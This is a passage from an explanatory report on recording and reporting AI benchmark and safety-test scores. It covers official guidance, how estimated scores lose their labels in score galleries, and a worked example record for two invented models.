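None of the three completed cards lists an outside risk assessment, and the team found no formal process for disputing a published score. Three models are too few to show how common these gaps are. The template also has no columns for the number of items, the judge or the interval, so a completed card would lack much of the information needed for an error budget unless the developer added it in the footnotes.

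### What official guidance asks for

The third part of NIST's voluntary guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2 (draft, 30 January 2026), covers analysing and reporting results. NAAIMES's international guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), still links to the draft, which suggests that NIST had not yet published a final version.

NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the EU, builds on NIST's draft with advice for third-party evaluators. It asks them to report why they ran the test and, if they adjust the prompts or scoring rules between runs, to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A reader could then see, for example, that an evaluator had tried 12 sets of judge instructions and published the lowest harmful-response rate. It also advises evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

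NAAIMES recommends that evaluators score every compared model in the same way, but allows them to prompt models differently when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A record therefore needs to state whether the prompts were identical or tailored to each model. The guidance doesn't cover red-team tests, so it gives no specific advice on reporting the number of attack attempts.

NIST's other 2026 document, AI 800-3, is a published report on statistics. NIST used results from 22 models on three ability benchmarks to demonstrate *generalised linear mixed models*, which can separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. According to Future Ethics's summary of the report, NIST criticises evaluators for leaving their assumptions unstated and for confusing a model's accuracy on particular questions with its expected accuracy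 on similar ones. A record should therefore state which of these two accuracies an interval describes and how the evaluator calculated the interval.

NIST's newer draft testing framework, AI 200-2 (2026), was open for comment until 6 October. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act already requires evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk, as Dhar and colleagues note. The EU's code of practice for such models also calls for evidence that the evaluations are valid and reproducible, according to NAAIMES.

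### How an estimate loses its label

Raschka (2026) copies Artificial Analysis's index scores into a public gallery of model designs. If Artificial Analysis gives only an estimate, the gallery records it in the same "Total score" field as measured totals. Raschka explains this on the gallery's method page, but a person or program that copies only the field can't tell which scores are estimates.

In the snapshot dated 2 November 2026, 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a total on the current version of the index. Raschka doesn't say how many of these totals are estimates, but the category scores sometimes help to identify them. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, and its scores in the four equally weighted categories average 26.05, so the total appears to come from results on the individual tests. A total without category scores would deserve more checking.

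The gallery already stores the snapshot date and index version, keeps scores from the previous version in separate fields, and leaves a model's current score blank if only an old one exists. Keeping estimates in a separate field too would solve most of the problem. A program reading measured scores would then find an empty cell where only an estimate exists, and anyone who wanted the estimate would have to request it.

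A label in a neighbouring column, such as BenchLM's "Supported" or "Estimated", is less safe because people can copy the number without it. The company that publishes the estimate needs to label it in its data feed as well as on its website, so that galleries that collect scores automatically also receive the label. Rankings should exclude estimates unless the user asks for them. When a measured score becomes available, the estimate's record should link to it.

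### A complete record for a measured score and an estimate

The table gives full records for Pine and Spruce, the two invented models with attack success rates of 10% and 18%. The laboratory, benchmark, software and all other details are also invented.

| Field | Pine | Spruce |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of score | Measured | Estimated; nobody has run the test on this model |
| Score | 10% attack success rate (40 of 400); lower is safer | 18% attack success rate; lower is safer |
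| 95% interval | 7.4% to 13.3%; Wilson method; covers sampling error only | 5% to 31%; assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 6.8 points |
| Model version | Pine 2.1, released 3 August 2026 | Spruce 4.0, released 20 August 2026 |
| Access route | Developer's paid service, with its filters on | None |
| Date | Tested 14 September 2026; recorded 16 September | Calculated 18 September 2026 from scores collected on 15 September |
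| Benchmark | Quarry Safety Test 1.2; all 400 English requests; hash of the item file published | Quarry Safety Test 1.2 |
| Harness and settings | OpenGate 3.4; temperature 0; replies of up to 512 tokens | None |
| Prompts | Direct requests; no system prompt | None |
| Judge | J-2, version of 1 July 2026; instructions published; caught 18 of 20 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 2 of 180 harmless ones | None; the input scores come from several judges |
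| Attempts | One per request | The estimate is for one per request |
| Who produced it | Fernhill Lab, a third party | Fernhill Lab, a third party |
| Who paid | Public research grant; the developer waived its usage fees | Public research grant |
| Method | Share of replies that the judge called harmful | Matrix completion with two factors, version 1.3 |
| Inputs | The 400 replies | 14 published scores for Spruce (12 for ability, 2 for safety; 11 from its developer) and the scores of 80 other models |
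| Known weakness | Direct requests only | The error size comes mainly from ability tests |
| Source address | Permanent link to the run | Permanent link to the calculation and input scores |
| Replaced by | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

A reader can check Pine's score using the judge's error rates. If the true rate is 10%, the judge should catch 36 of the 40 harmful replies and wrongly flag 4 of the 360 harmless ones. It would therefore report 40, so the errors cancel out and the score needs no correction.

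Most readers will see only a sentence about each score. For Pine, it could be:

> "In September 2026, Fernhill Lab sent 400 harmful requests to Pine 2.1, which gave harmful replies to 40 of them (10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points)."

For Spruce, it could be:

> "Nobody has run this test on Spruce 4.0, but its results on other tests suggest a rate of about 18%, with a plausible range of 5% to 31%."

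The second sentence begins with the fact that no test was run, because people who shorten a quotation often cut the end. It also avoids the word "scored", which would imply that Spruce had been tested.

### The cost of full reporting and the case for withholding items

Most of these fields are easy to record because the harness already logs them. Every Eval Ever provides software that converts the logs of three widely used harnesses, including HELM. *Evaluation Cards* argues that long forms filled in by hand duplicate work and that few evaluators have adopted them, so it accepts partial records. Measuring the judge's error rates takes more effort because people have to label a sample of replies.

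Poor records also cost money if someone has to repeat the test. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing about 230,000 results would cost between $4,000 and $370,000 in model fees. Their middle estimate works out at 96 cents per result, assuming 1,000 short questions and a judge that adds 60% to the amount of text. They consider the total far too low because it leaves out agent tests, repeated runs and human labelling. But if the model is still available, re-running a short test may be cheaper than searching for missing details.

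An evaluator can report a test fully without publishing its items. NAAIMES suggests keeping them private to reduce the risk of contamination, and NIST has launched a programme that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outsiders can check part of a private test if the evaluator publishes the number of items on each subject, the result for each item without its text, and a hash of the complete item file. If a second laboratory later runs the test in private, it can use the hash to confirm that it has the same items. One hash for the whole file is safer than one for each item, because anyone who guessed an item's exact wording could confirm the guess from that item's hash. The evaluator can publish the less dangerous items after retiring the test.

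A report that keeps its test items private should still state the model version, the test date, the number of items, the number of attempts allowed, and who ran and paid for the test.
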